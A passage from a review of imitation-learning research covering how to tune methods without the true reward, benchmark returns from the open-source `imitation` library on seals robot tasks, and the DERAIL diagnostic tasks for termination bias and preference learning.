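- **Imitation return** is the sum of the learned rewards over an episode.

State divergence worked best for all three methods. When the simulated users chose both the method and its settings by state divergence, their policies did about as well as the demonstrator, on average, in both groups of tasks. Action error was less reliable because it ignores where the agent's actions lead, but policies chosen with it reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's score in some cases. Novelty worked well for the walkers and runners but less well for the hand. Holding back some demonstrations to compute these measures brought little benefit, so a user may as well train on all of them.

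Imitation return, the sum of the learned reward, did poorly at ranking policies and was usually worse than action error. Hussenot and colleagues explain that an adversarial reward changes throughout training, so a return of 500 in one run and 600 in another are not on the same scale. The comparison directly tests whether learned rewards can rank finished policies, but each policy was scored with the reward from its own run. A single frozen reward might rank them better.

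On the hand tasks, all three methods did much worse when their settings were chosen by a substitute for the true return than when they were chosen by the true return itself. Published returns can therefore greatly overstate what a user would get. Selection by true return even produced some imitators that beat their expert, which Hussenot and colleagues regard as an artefact of the selection. Suppose 25 configurations each average 0.95 of the expert's return, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. If each configuration is run once, the best run will score about 1.05, although no configuration beats the expert on average.

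Users can also borrow settings from a similar task whose reward is known. Hussenot and colleagues tested this too, and expected its success to depend strongly on how similar the tasks are. *Apprenticeship Learning*, Hussenot's (2022) doctoral thesis at the University of Lille, presents both approaches to tuning alongside PWIL, which he helped design to have very few settings. Having fewer settings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since PWIL also lost performance on the hand tasks when tuned without the true return.

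These results come from demonstrations by trained policies. State divergence may work less well with human recordings, like those for the door and the hammer. There the agent can't match the expert's states exactly because its episodes have a different length. State divergence also needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which is easy to define for joint angles but harder for camera images.

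Researchers continued to tune with the true reward. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluates each configuration ten times during training, with ten episodes each time, and keeps the configuration with the highest average in any single evaluation. Taking the maximum across both evaluations and configurations favors lucky results. *RACE* (2026), which cites Hussenot and colleagues, is about the related problem of choosing between saved versions of a robot policy without running them.

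### The imitation library

A weak implementation of an old method makes a new one look good. To provide reliable baselines, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues created the open-source library `imitation`, which contains seven methods, including GAIL, AIRL, behavioural cloning and the preference method of Christiano and colleagues. Automated tests run 98% of its code. The authors also published returns for four of the methods on the seals robots, with 95% confidence intervals from five seeds:

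| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −356 ± 22 | −272 ± 36 | −60 ± 59 | 1 ± 7 | −22 ± 63 |
| Expert | 2408 ± 110 | 3465 ± 162 | 2631 ± 19 | 298 ± 1 | 2673 ± 112 |
| GAIL | 2126 ± 119 | 3010 ± 157 | 2671 ± 27 | 294 ± 2 | 2643 ± 98 |
| AIRL | −110 ± 37 | 3444 ± 189 | 2675 ± 24 | 276 ± 6 | 722 ± 81 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1953 ± 123 | 3446 ± 130 | 2243 ± 20 | 283 ± 1 | 2512 ± 86 |
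| DAgger | 2321 ± 127 | 4172 ± 104 | 442 ± 9 | 289 ± 2 | 2669 ± 110 |

In DAgger, the expert provides the right action for states that the learner visits. The learner's return on HalfCheetah is well above the expert's. This may be another effect of selection, or it may be because the learner leaves out some of the expert's random variation.

GAIL comes close to the expert on all five robots even though a fall no longer ends the episode, so it doesn't need termination bias to succeed. AIRL nearly fails on Ant and gets only about a quarter of the way from random to expert on Walker. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues note that the original AIRL paper used a modified Ant and never tested Walker, so AIRL may be bad at these tasks. Behavioural cloning gets at least 81% of the expert's return on every robot without learning a reward, so a near-expert return on these tasks is not evidence that a method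 has learned a good reward.

The `imitation` library was very active in 2022. Its maintainers had approved 103 changes in six months, while the original GAIL and AIRL code had not changed for over four years. Stable Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement-learning library, had dropped its own imitation methods in favour of `imitation`. These figures don't show how well `imitation` is maintained in 2026. The published benchmark has also become harder to repeat exactly, because it uses the outdated version 3 of the Gym robot tasks.

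### Small tasks that isolate faults

When a method fails on Ant, researchers can't tell why from the return. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) designed tiny tasks that each test one aspect of a method, much as programmers test single functions. They ran each method with 15 seeds and mostly default settings. The tasks are part of the seals benchmark suite.

One pair of tasks tests for termination bias. The agent can move between two states until ten steps have passed, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns 1 in one task and −1 in the other. The GAIL implementations in `imitation` and the older Stable Baselines matched the expert when steps earned 1 but did worse than random when they earned −1. The GAIL implementation in the code released with AIRL did the reverse. Two papers could therefore both report results for "GAIL" on Hopper even though termination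 bias helps one implementation there and hurts the other.

Preference learning gave erratic results on both tasks. The script compared segments of equal length, which all have the same total reward here, so the comparisons contained no information. The reward network kept its random initial values, and some runs matched the expert by luck.

Another task tests whether a learned reward still works from a new starting point. The agent chooses between two actions at each of two successive forks in a tree. The expert always picks action 1 and reaches the best of four endings, but the learner starts at the second fork in the other half of the tree, where action 0 is right. When rewards learned from demonstrations depended on the action, they led to worse returns than random choice because they assigned more reward to action 1. State-only rewards did about as well as random choice, since no demonstration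 covers this half of the tree. Preference learning succeeded because it compares examples of the learner's own behavior.

Demonstrations have an advantage over preferences when success is hard to find. In the Branching task, the agent has to make ten correct choices in a row between two options and gets no reward otherwise, so random behaviour succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. An imitator can copy the route, but a preference learner must find it by chance before the scripted comparisons can favour it. Freire and colleagues think the policy adds to the problem, because it avoids a newly found good state if the untrained reward model happens to rate it low, and that state then never reappears in the comparisons. When they made 10% of the actions random while collecting segments for comparison, returns across the tasks were about the same as before or substantially higher.

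Small tasks can also help show whether results differ because of the implementation or the method. On a task where the agent must follow a curve, the `imitation` version of AIRL came close to the expert, while the original AIRL code did worse than random. Because Freire and colleagues didn't tune the settings, the gap may come from poor defaults as well as bugs.
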